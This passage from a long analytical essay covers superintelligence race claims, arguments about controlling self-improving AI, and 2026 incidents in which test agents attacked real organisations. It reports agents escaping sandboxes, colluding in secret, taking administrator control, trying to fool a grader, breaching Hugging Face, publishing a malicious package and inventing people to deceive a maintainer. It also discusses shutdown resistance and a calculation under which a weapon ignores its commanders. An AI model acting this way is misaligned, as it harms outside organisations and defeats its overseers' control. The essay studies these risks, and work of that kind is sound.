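Meink aims to put AI into service quickly. In the foreword to the Department of the Air Force's *DAF AI Strategy*, he wrote that the focus was on tools that are ready for combat, "not on developing AI for its own sake." He wants at least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft, autonomous aircraft that fly alongside crewed fighters, by 2032, along with 500 cheaper uncrewed aircraft (ExecutiveGov's *Troy Meink on Air Force's Crewed-Uncrewed Force Design*). The Pentagon requested nearly $1 billion for the Collaborative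 Combat Aircraft in its 2027 budget (ExecutiveGov's *How the Air Force Is Deploying AI*). In a 2025 Air Force test of AI for battle planning, two companies' systems produced more than 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, far more than a commander could read in a battle.

Some American policies are hard to reconcile with a race to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues point out that the government has repeatedly loosened its chip export controls and allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 to China under certain conditions. A government that expected the first superintelligence to decide the world's future would have little reason to sell its main rival the means to build one. The effect on China may be small, since Nvidia's August 2026 revenue forecast assumed no data-centre sales there. Rendall and colleagues also see none of the secrecy that surrounded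 the nuclear arms race. In early 2025 the administration targeted most federal employees working on AI for dismissal, as part of a wider purge of recent hires.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They quote the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

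That may be right about the Chinese state, but some Chinese companies openly aim for superintelligence. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the technology company Alibaba, told its annual cloud-computing conference that AGI was only a starting point and that the final goal was artificial superintelligence. He described three stages, in which AI first learns from people, then acts on their behalf, and finally improves itself (recursive self-improvement) and surpasses them. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, and Wu said it would add more.

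Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview translated by the newsletter ChinaTalk that his company was pursuing AGI and that its main problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Like their American competitors, DeepSeek and Alibaba had commercial reasons to talk about grand goals. Alibaba, for example, sells computing power, so it benefits if customers expect to need much more of it. But their leaders' statements show that the idea of superintelligence is not confined to the United States.

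The Chinese government's plans concentrate on using AI throughout the economy. In its 2017 *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, the State Council aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 targets more than 70 per cent adoption of new AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. A country could meet both adoption targets with AI far short of superintelligence. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI development should focus on applications and that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable.

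An April 2023 Politburo statement is harder to interpret. It called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a phrase that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, and in the same sentence to preventing risks. The statement may have reflected interest in AGI, or it may simply have been a response to the release of ChatGPT a few months earlier.

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has more obviously competitive aims. China's 2019 defence white paper states that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and the 2017 AI plan calls for AI to support military command, simulation and equipment. Elsa Kania, a specialist on the PLA, reported in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) that some PLA thinkers expected combat to become too fast for human minds to follow. They called this point a "singularity", but combat could become that fast without AI ever designing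 its own successors.

In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy examined 343 AI contracts from the PLA's public procurement records for 2020. The contracts covered practical uses such as autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis, maintenance and target recognition. Like the Pentagon's projects, they suggest a military trying to put AI to use. But they predate today's general-purpose models, and a secret superintelligence project would not appear in public records.

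China's restraint might also be involuntary. If a shortage of chips keeps it from competing at the frontier, more chips could change its policy. In August 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that some Chinese officials were privately discussing forms of AI arms control. Evan Medeiros, a former US National Security Council official, told the newspaper that these officials recognised a gap in capability that might favour the United States. A state that is behind has good reason to want limits, whether or not it would race if it were ahead. Rendall and colleagues add that China might feel forced to race if it believed the United States was racing. Mistaken American claims that China is racing could therefore help to start a race.

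### Companies that stopped

Companies provide most of the money for frontier AI. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. That total includes ordinary cloud services, but it is roughly 700 times the Pentagon's $1 billion request for autonomous aircraft. Company decisions are therefore the best available test of how competition affects the safety of frontier AI.

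Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped this pledge on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous models, took effect. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This roughly matches what Armstrong's model predicts for a leader whose rival is close behind.

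Yet six months later companies did pause some training and testing, after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had suspended, for two weeks, some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

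OpenAI went further in September, after an agent evaded restrictions on its internet access. The company said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, and resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Meta also said it had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

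The August pause did not obviously cause OpenAI to fall behind. GPT-6 Astra began reaching customers on 3 September, and four days later the model shared first place with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis's index of model capability. By the end of the month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead by five points. OpenAI's September pause can't explain this lead, because Anthropic released Opus 5.5 before OpenAI announced the pause. Investors do not seem to have lost confidence in OpenAI either. Bloomberg reported on 29 September that the company was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March.

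A rough calculation suggests why a short pause is affordable. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its Capabilities Index has been rising by about 14 points a year. Even if a company made no progress at all for two weeks, it would fall behind by only

$$14\times\frac{2}{52}\approx 0.5 \text{ points}$$

This is about half the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. If recursive self-improvement made progress ten times faster, the same pause would set the company back by more than five points. A company that pauses today might therefore refuse to pause during an intelligence explosion, when the risks would probably be greater.

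Rival companies did not stop development after the September incident at OpenAI. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two days later, and Google announced its next frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, though it restricted access at first. Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together. OpenAI did promise to match Anthropic's offer to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but that is a much smaller concession than halting development.

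The pauses show that companies sometimes stop despite competition. But most were partial, and the longest with a known duration lasted only weeks. They are also weak evidence that companies will act against their own interests. OpenAI faced a Senate investigation after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so continuing as before could have hurt the company more than stopping. None of the companies has had to decide whether to pause for many months if that meant letting a rival reach superintelligence first.

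### Race talk as lobbying

Companies may also exaggerate the race to avoid regulation. Rendall and colleagues note that the technology industry does much of the lobbying about Chinese competition. In an August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Rendall and colleagues compare such claims with past cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain overstated foreign threats. In the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, for example, US Air Force intelligence greatly overestimated the number of Soviet long-range missiles, and the Air Force stood to gain from a larger American missile force.

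The same conflict of interest affects the advice that Congress receives. Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission that proposed the AGI programme, was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, the maker of Maven. In 2025 Cruz tried to stop states from regulating AI, according to Government Technology's *Ted Cruz's Campaign to Keep Government Out of AI*. At the time, technology lobbyists were seeking a government-backed testing scheme that would give their products legitimacy and leave them free to operate as they saw fit. Cruz also proposed a regulatory "sandbox" that would give developers more flexibility to test and release new AI products. In *ICYMI*, he justified his approach by saying that the United States must win the race so that AI carries Western rather than authoritarian values.

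However, companies do not always use the race to argue against rules. In September 2026 OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Congress to pass national AI safety regulation before it adjourned. Vice President JD Vance called such requests a "Trojan horse", and Cruz had earlier dismissed warnings about AI as the work of wealthy entrepreneurs and their corporate allies. Their suspicion has some basis, since large companies can afford to comply with rules that would ruin a small competitor, and a national law might replace stricter state ones.

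A warning about China or about AI can serve a company's interests and still be true. Palantir would profit from fear of China whether or not China is racing to superintelligence. Chinese plans and purchases are better evidence on that question than the motives of American companies, and most of the plans and purchases made public are about putting AI to use.

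## Arguments that a self-improving system could or could not be controlled

A government that built a self-improving system before its rivals would still have to control it. No such system exists, so arguments about whether anyone could control one rest on theory, analogy and a few mathematical results.

### Whether most goals lead to power

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals would have many of the same intermediate ones. An AI that maps the ocean floor and one that proves theorems would both achieve more with extra computers and money, and neither would achieve anything further once somebody switched it off. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro described the idea in 2008, and Nick Bostrom later listed five such intermediate goals: self-preservation, protecting one's goals from change, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. If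 the argument is right, an AI could resist shutdown even if nobody had programmed it to value survival.

Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the argument a mathematical form in 2021. In a simplified version, an AI can either shut down, which leads to a single outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If someone assigned the ten outcomes different values at random, shutdown would have the highest value only one time in ten, or one time in 100 if there were 99 other outcomes.

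In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger add weapons to the list of intermediate goals. They start with an AI whose goal has no limit in space or time, such as making as many people as possible happy. Its creators, governments and other AIs could get in its way, so it would need the means to defeat them. They define militarisation as acquiring anything that can kill an opponent or change its will without negotiation, along with strategies for winning.

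They don't think good intentions would prevent this. A benevolent AI would have to protect everyone from other AIs, and it might sacrifice some lives if it expected to do enough good by winning. An AI with more modest goals would have to set them aside until it had won, or it would lose to a rival that did the same. Even two benevolent AIs might arm against each other, because neither could be sure of the other's goals.

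The amount of violence would depend on how quickly the first AI improved and how many rivals it had. A vastly superior AI could win with little force. An early one would be less capable and short of time, so it might choose crude and destructive methods. Turchin and Denkenberger estimate that if 1,000 teams succeeded at random times within a year, the first two would be about eight hours apart, compared with roughly a month if there were ten teams. They concede that most AI teams aren't trying to build general intelligence.

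They also expect military projects to advance faster than civilian ones. An AI that turned against its makers early would have to escape from them while improving itself, whereas one that cooperated could concentrate on improving and get help when it ran into trouble. The makers most willing to help an AI gain power over the outside world would probably be armed forces or people with similar aims.

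But a system built for defence would start with distorted values. Its makers would have designed it to treat part of humanity as enemies. The makers would also probably be unusually fond of risk and power, since more cautious people would have waited. A system that was better at violence than at negotiation would tend to choose violence, and it might keep arming against possible enemies forever. Turchin and Denkenberger compare this with the Soviet Union, which spent vast sums on its armed forces instead of its workers' welfare.

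Turchin and Denkenberger rely largely on historical analogies like this one. Armed forces also have not taken the lead so far, since private companies build the most capable models and the Pentagon buys them. Turchin and Denkenberger allow for this and suggest that governments might seize civilian research once its military value becomes clear.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the usefulness of power to an AI doesn't show that the AI would take it. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He thinks an argument for catastrophe has to show that many AIs would seek power even if doing so permanently disempowered humanity, and he finds none that does. He accepts that training can produce the wrong goals, as when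 an AI trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys for their own sake. But he thinks small errors in simple systems are weak evidence for enormous errors in sophisticated ones.

He also argues that Turner's theorem counts possible values without showing which values an AI is likely to have. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Three of the four are crimes, but it would be absurd to infer that most people would prefer a crime. Upbringing makes some values far more likely than others, and training could do the same for an AI.

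The number of states also depends on how one describes the options. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states where the AI counts sheep and from which it can never leave. By the same theorem, most AIs would then tend to choose counting sheep. If a sophisticated AI would see that counting sheep is much the same as being switched off, then the number of states is not a good guide to its choices.

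This is a strong objection to the theorem, but Thorstad's evidence that modern models have absorbed human values is weaker. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds. But a model can know what people consider wrong and still do it, and its answer to a hypothetical question is little evidence of what a far more capable system would do with real power. Thorstad shows that the argument for catastrophic power-seeking is unproven, but not that such behaviour is unlikely.

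Thorstad's objections also address only half of Turchin and Denkenberger's case. Their claim that an AI with unlimited goals would arm itself depends on instrumental convergence. Their claim about military projects doesn't depend on it, because the developers would choose the goal of defeating rivals and train the system to pursue it. If training shapes values as strongly as Thorstad thinks, he should worry about training systems for war. Limited goals would reduce the danger in both cases. A system ordered to defend one harbour for one week has little use for world power, but a government that wanted lasting security might set a goal without those limits.

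### Drift across generations

Even if the first system had the goals its makers intended, its successors might not. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that a self-improving AI would also face this problem. It could change its own code while running, at the risk of crashing, or it could improve a copy and test it. If the copy failed the test, the original would have to shut down a system more capable than itself. Humans would have to do the same if the first superintelligence failed their tests.

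Suppose each generation keeps its predecessor's intended goals with probability 0.99, and nobody corrects any failures. If the failures are independent, the chance that the goals survive 50 generations is

$$0.99^{50}\approx 0.61$$

Jack Clark of Anthropic uses the same arithmetic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. He calculates that the accuracy of an alignment method would fall from 99.9 per cent to about 95 per cent after 50 generations and about 60 per cent after 500. If each generation took a week, 50 generations would take less than a year.

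If tests caught nine out of ten failures before release and engineers restored the intended goals each time, the chance of a lasting failure would drop from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 per generation. The probability that the goals survive 50 generations would then rise from 61 to 95 per cent.

Tests before release only slow the decline, but repairs to systems already in use can stop it. Let $c$ be the chance, in each generation, that engineers find an earlier failure and repair it. The probability that the current generation has the intended goals then settles at

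$$\frac{c}{c+0.01}$$

| Chance of repairing an earlier failure, per generation | Intended goals after 50 generations | Intended goals after 500 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 68% | 50% |
| 10% | 91% | 91% |
| 50% | 98% | 98% |

Even a modest chance of repair is therefore enough to keep the intended goals in place most of the time. But the repairs must keep working as the systems become more capable, and a system with the wrong goals might resist them. If engineers had a 10 per cent chance of repair for the first 20 generations and none afterwards, the probability that the intended goals were in place after 50 generations would be about 68 per cent, only slightly better than with no repairs. A single misaligned generation might also do irreparable harm before anyone could repair the system.

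Goals could also survive if failures became rarer with each generation. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that a proof of impossibility would have to show, for instance, that no AI could modify itself many times and keep the total probability of failure low. But if the chance of failure were 1 per cent in the first generation and halved in each later one, the intended goals would survive any number of generations with a probability of about 98 per cent.

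More capable AIs might be able to keep their goals intact from one generation to the next, because they would be better engineers and, if instrumental convergence is right, would have reason to protect those goals. But they would protect whatever goals they had by then, including mistaken ones. Getting the goals right would therefore matter most in the early generations, which people can still check.

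*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) emphasises that rare failures also add up within a single generation. If 10,000 drones each made 100 decisions a day, an error rate of one in a million would produce about one error every day.

### What computer science has proved

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that the control problem is subject to a limit on what any computer can do. They prove that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether running it would harm people. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable.

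The proof builds on Alan Turing's result from the 1930s that no program can tell, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If someone had a perfect harm checker, they could use it to find out whether any given program stops. They would write a second program that runs the first in isolation and then, if the first finishes, does something harmful. The second program would be harmful only if the first one stopped, so the checker's answer would reveal whether the first one stops. Turing proved that no program can do this in every case, so a perfect harm checker cannot exist.

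For example, the first program might search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have wondered since 1742 whether such a number exists, and a perfect harm checker would settle the question.

The theorem only rules out a checker that correctly classifies every program as safe or unsafe. It allows one that classifies some programs as "unknown", and a cautious military could use only those classified as safe. Engineers can also prove properties of a particular program even though no method works for all programs. To illustrate the difficulty, Alfonseca and colleagues mention about 40 tiny programs, each with only five internal states, that experts believed would run forever but could not prove it. In 2024 an online group of amateurs and researchers finished proving whether each program of that size eventually stops.

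In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept the theorem but conclude that developers should build in safety from the start instead of trying to verify a finished AI. If the basic components have a property, and every permitted way of combining them preserves it, then everything built from them has it too. In a self-improving system, this would prevent the goals from drifting, because every permitted change would preserve them. But the restriction would also rule out many improvements, including some that a rival would be willing to make.

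The simplest design from Melo and colleagues adds a filter to a model that always finishes its calculations. A judging program examines each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one. The guarantee is only as good as the judging program, and writing one that captures what people want is hard. An agent makes the task harder because it runs a model repeatedly and may never stop, so Melo and colleagues would force it to finish after a set number of steps. A program that judged one step at a time could still approve a series of actions that each looked harmless but together caused harm.

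Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated replies of this kind, arguing that engineers can verify only very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a superintelligence useful against epidemics or poverty would need powerful sensors and information about the whole world. This is a judgement about usefulness that their theorem does not prove, though it could still be right. Even a system that accepts only 300 bits of input, far less than a short email, has about $2\times10^{90}$ possible inputs, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody could check them one by one, so a proof would have to rely on the system's structure.

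Großmann, who is sceptical that anyone can guarantee alignment, agrees that worst-case results don't make every restricted system hard to verify. He also discusses Guaranteed Safe AI, a 2024 proposal that combines a model of the world, a definition of safety and a program that proves the AI meets the definition. The proof guarantees safety in the real world only if the model is accurate. For example, a proof that a weapon would attack only sites listed as military would not have ruled out the missile strike on the school in Minab, because the school was listed as military.

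Yampolskiy makes a broader claim, that nobody can fully control a superintelligence by any method. He considers four kinds of control, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop:

- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop.
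- Under delegated control, it decides for itself where to go, and might take the passenger to a gym for the exercise.

As the car becomes better at judging what is good for the passenger, the passenger has less say. Yampolskiy concludes that humanity can be "either protected or respected, but not both".

He imagines giving an AI the order "Disobey!" to try to prove that even explicit control is impossible. If the AI obeys the order, it disobeys, and if it disobeys, it does what the order said. This shows that no machine can obey every order. But no soldier could obey that order either, yet armies still control their soldiers. An AI that rejected contradictory orders could still be controllable in practice.

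Yampolskiy's stronger argument is that control must be proved with certainty, because a single failure might cause extinction, and that nobody has shown the problem to be solvable. He also concedes that trading some capability for some control could produce a very beneficial system with only limited risk. He quotes several optimists, including the researcher Tobias Baumann, who put the chance of successful alignment at about 80 per cent after allowing for the views of others. Baumann reasoned that designers can choose an AI's goals and structure freely, and that only one of many approaches has to work. Neither man's argument proves whether such a system can be controlled.

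### Checking work that people do not understand

Most supervision consists of checking work, which is harder for people who don't understand it. Checking an answer can still be much easier than finding it. For example, an engineer who could never have written a faster program can still time it. But no quick test can show whether a change in training will give a system different goals ten generations later. Clark warns that if AI systems begin to shape the research agenda for their own training, people may not have the instincts to judge that work.

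The volume of work that AI researchers produce also makes them harder to oversee. If a team can read 1,000 pages a week and its AI researchers write 10,000, the team has to rely on summaries in which each page covers ten pages of work. If the AI researchers became ten times more productive, each page would have to cover 100. Another AI would probably write the summaries, so the team would also have to trust that AI to include anything alarming.

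Roger Conant and Ross Ashby proved a theorem in cybernetics, the study of control systems, which states roughly that a good controller must contain a model of whatever it controls. Yampolskiy infers that people cannot control a superintelligence, because they cannot model one. But a controller only has to model what it needs to keep within limits. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without any model of the people who open the windows. Similarly, a team could restrict a system's access to weapons without understanding the system's mathematics. Yampolskiy reports general agreement that such restrictions are temporary at best, because a more capable system might find ways around them and a heavily restricted one would be less useful.

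One proposal is to have each AI system check its successor. People would verify the first system thoroughly, it would check a slightly more capable one, and so on, so that no checker would have to assess a system far beyond its own ability. Governments might find this attractive because AI checkers could work as fast as the systems they supervised. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) raise the related question of which safety research a US national project should hand over to AI first. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. They regard loss of control as the default result of building superintelligence soon, and would rather halt development than rely on a national project.

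The checker and its successor may share a flaw. A comment on the forum page *Scalable oversight at Resolution* objects that similar models would make similar errors throughout the research, with nothing independent to correct them. If each checker missed 10 per cent of dangerous flaws, three independent checkers would all miss the same flaw only 0.1 per cent of the time. But if 5 per cent of flaws were invisible to every checker because they had all learned from the same data, three checkers would still miss about 5 per cent, and adding more could not bring the figure below 5 per cent.

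Using models from different developers, or keeping an old and well-tested model as a checker, would make the models' errors less alike, but not fully independent, since most developers train on much of the same text. Secrecy would worsen the problem for a military project, because fewer outside experts could examine its checkers. People would also have to ensure that the checker and its successor did not cooperate against them, and researchers have already seen agents hide their coordination from monitors.

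AI checkers could still reduce the risk, especially if each generation were only slightly more capable than the last and developers had time to investigate every warning. An intelligence explosion would make both conditions harder to meet. Automation also speeds up research most where results are easy to measure, and a successor's goals are hard to measure. Capabilities could therefore advance faster than methods for checking goals, even if AI did the research on both.

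### Why a weapon is hard to make corrigible

A self-improving system would be much easier to control if it cooperated. Researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets its authorised operators change its goals, restrain it or shut it down, even when this stops it from achieving its current goal. A corrigible system could have the wrong goals without causing a disaster, because people could still correct those goals.

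Corrigibility does not follow from ordinary goals. Suppose an AI has a 90 per cent chance of completing a task worth 1 if it stays on, and no chance if somebody switches it off. Staying on has an expected value of 0.9 and shutdown has a value of 0, so the AI does better by avoiding shutdown. Its designers could reward it for being shut down, but a reward below 0.9 would still leave it with reason to resist, and a reward above 0.9 would give it reason to get itself shut down. Only a reward of exactly 0.9 would make it indifferent, and the required reward would change whenever the estimated chance of success changed.

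The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes making an AI uncertain about what people want, so that it has to learn from their behaviour. Yampolskiy quotes him as saying that this may be a first step towards a theoretical solution. An attempt to stop such an AI would give it useful information. Suppose an action has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the operators and a 20 per cent chance of costing them 20. If the AI acts without asking, the average result is

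$$0.8\times10-0.2\times20=4$$

If the AI waits for operators who know whether an action is harmful or good, they will stop the harmful actions and allow the good ones, giving an average result of 8. The AI therefore does better by accepting their decision. This benefit would shrink if the AI became surer of its own judgement, or if the operators often made mistakes.

A weapon has a further problem, because the order to stop might come from the enemy. Turchin and Denkenberger warn that in a cyberwar one side might rewrite the goals of the other side's AI. Let $h$ be the chance that an enemy controls the command link. The enemy would stop the good actions and allow the harmful ones, for an average result of $-4$. Accepting commands is then better than acting alone only if

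$$8(1-h)-4h>4$$

This is true only when $h$ is below one third. A weapon that estimated the risk of enemy control at 40 per cent would calculate that ignoring its commanders was the better choice. An enemy might be able to cause this without breaking into the link, by raising the weapon's estimate of that risk above one third.

Yampolskiy puts this conflict more starkly, arguing that if malicious people cannot control an AI, the rest of us cannot either. This is too strong, because locks routinely keep thieves out while letting owners in. In the 1960s, the United States began fitting coded locks to some of its nuclear weapons so that only people with the right codes could arm them. Encryption can likewise allow a weapon to authenticate orders, provided the enemy hasn't stolen the keys or captured the people who hold them.

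No code can solve the problem of lost contact, however. If a weapon stops when it loses contact with its commanders, an enemy can disable it by jamming its radio. If it continues, its own side cannot call it back while the jamming lasts. A military that expects heavy jamming has good reason to let its weapons continue, which means giving up control of them when the fighting is most intense.

A self-improving system in a data centre would be easier to shut down, since its operators could cut the power. But a government that feared sabotage might give it backup generators and keep copies at several secret sites. These precautions would make the system harder for a rival to destroy, but also harder for its owners to shut down.

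## What tests and incidents show about control

Nobody can test a self-improving system yet, but ordinary AI agents sometimes ignore the limits their operators set. In 2026, two developers and a British government laboratory each described cases in which agents attacked real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, an AI evaluation organisation, has recorded 44 cases of agents acting against their users' wishes, escaping from tests or fabricating results.

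### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to capture a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber requests, to measure the models' full ability. It had also left out the instructions and the automatic review of risky actions that it adds to its commercial products. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed environment with no direct internet access, but all the agents could fetch software from the same internal store.

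Agents had been misusing this store since the spring. In May, a team at OpenAI noticed that some were leaving notes in it for one another and others were using it to reach the internet. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were passing messages, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents overloaded the store and it failed. OpenAI discovered that the agents had taken administrator control of the store. The company rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI did act on the last one, but it repaired the software without recognising how much the agents were cooperating.

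By 8 July agents were on the internet again. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of what they did next. Its three researchers, two from METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

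Many agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they had to exploit did not allow an attack. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed were among those 198. One agent, stuck on such a task, left a message in the store asking for ideas, and others found it and replied. About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and a few became coordinators who assigned work to hundreds of others.

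Within hours the agents worked out how to produce the right flag for any task without attacking anything. But they expected a grading program to read the records of their work and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI used no such program, so they could have passed by submitting the flags. Instead they looked for ways to fool the grader, and some hoped to find information about it on Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. METR had an AI system classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It classified 97 as seeking information about the grader or access to it, and 89 as looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts.

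On 10 July an agent found and shared working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed online. The next day agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours they went from one compromised process to administrator access across several groups of machines. They copied four private code repositories and ran code on 41 of the company's server processes. About 700 agents took part.

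Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that the task was "impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human and none that tried to. A few agents showed some restraint. One refused to join the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access because it considered this social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system).

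At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR thinks an outside process ended their runs but does not know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Three days later, it announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

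OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. Hugging Face had ended the attack a week before OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI found out because the agents had also attacked its research systems, which set off an alert on 19 July. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. OpenAI stopped the tests, and by 25 July it had halted all training and use of the research model.

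Hugging Face's investigators had trouble using commercial AI models to study the attack because the providers' safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, they switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model they could run on their own machines, and reconstructed a timeline of about 17,600 events. They found no sign that the agents had altered any public models or datasets.

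METR's account is more independent than OpenAI's, but it has limits. OpenAI chose the dates the account covered and could remove non-public information, although METR reports that the text notes every important removal. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. There were more than a thousand very long records, too many for the investigators to read in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the records as experiments.

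### Anthropic's three breaches

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations, according to GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions*. The models had been doing exercises much like OpenAI's. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulated network with no internet access, but they could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the models treated the real systems they reached as part of the exercise.

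In one case Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, a public software library that programmers use. The package stayed there for about an hour, according to The National CIO Review's *Anthropic Finds Claude Accessed Real Organizations During AI Security Testing*.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. A day later it identified the three breaches, the earliest of which dated from April, and it told the organisations on 27 July. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic reached had noticed anything, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

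These breaches are weaker evidence of misalignment than the attack on Hugging Face, because the models had been told that nothing around them was real. They suggest a more serious failure of supervision, because nobody noticed them for about three months. The breaches occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, an organisation that ran 100,000 such tests a day would have about four runs with breaches.

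### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators suspected the disclosures were a stunt to show off powerful products. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has no model to sell, found similar behaviour in July 2026.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. The institute deliberately gave the models internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

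In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of real harm, but it admits that in several cases the outcome depended on an alert person rather than a technical barrier.

The agents' activity began on 25 July. Three days later, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its machines and ended every run within an hour. None of the agents had tried to break out of the sandbox. AISI had not specifically told them to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. This doesn't fully explain what happened, because agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood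 that they were dealing with real people.

Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, and AISI thinks the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task. AISI saw only a few such events under very specific conditions, so it can't yet say how likely this behaviour is elsewhere.

### Evidence that people can keep control

In all three incidents, people shut the agents down once they knew what was happening. They were slow to find out, and some of their usual safeguards were missing.

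| Incident | Safeguards missing | Safeguards in place | When the operator stopped the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
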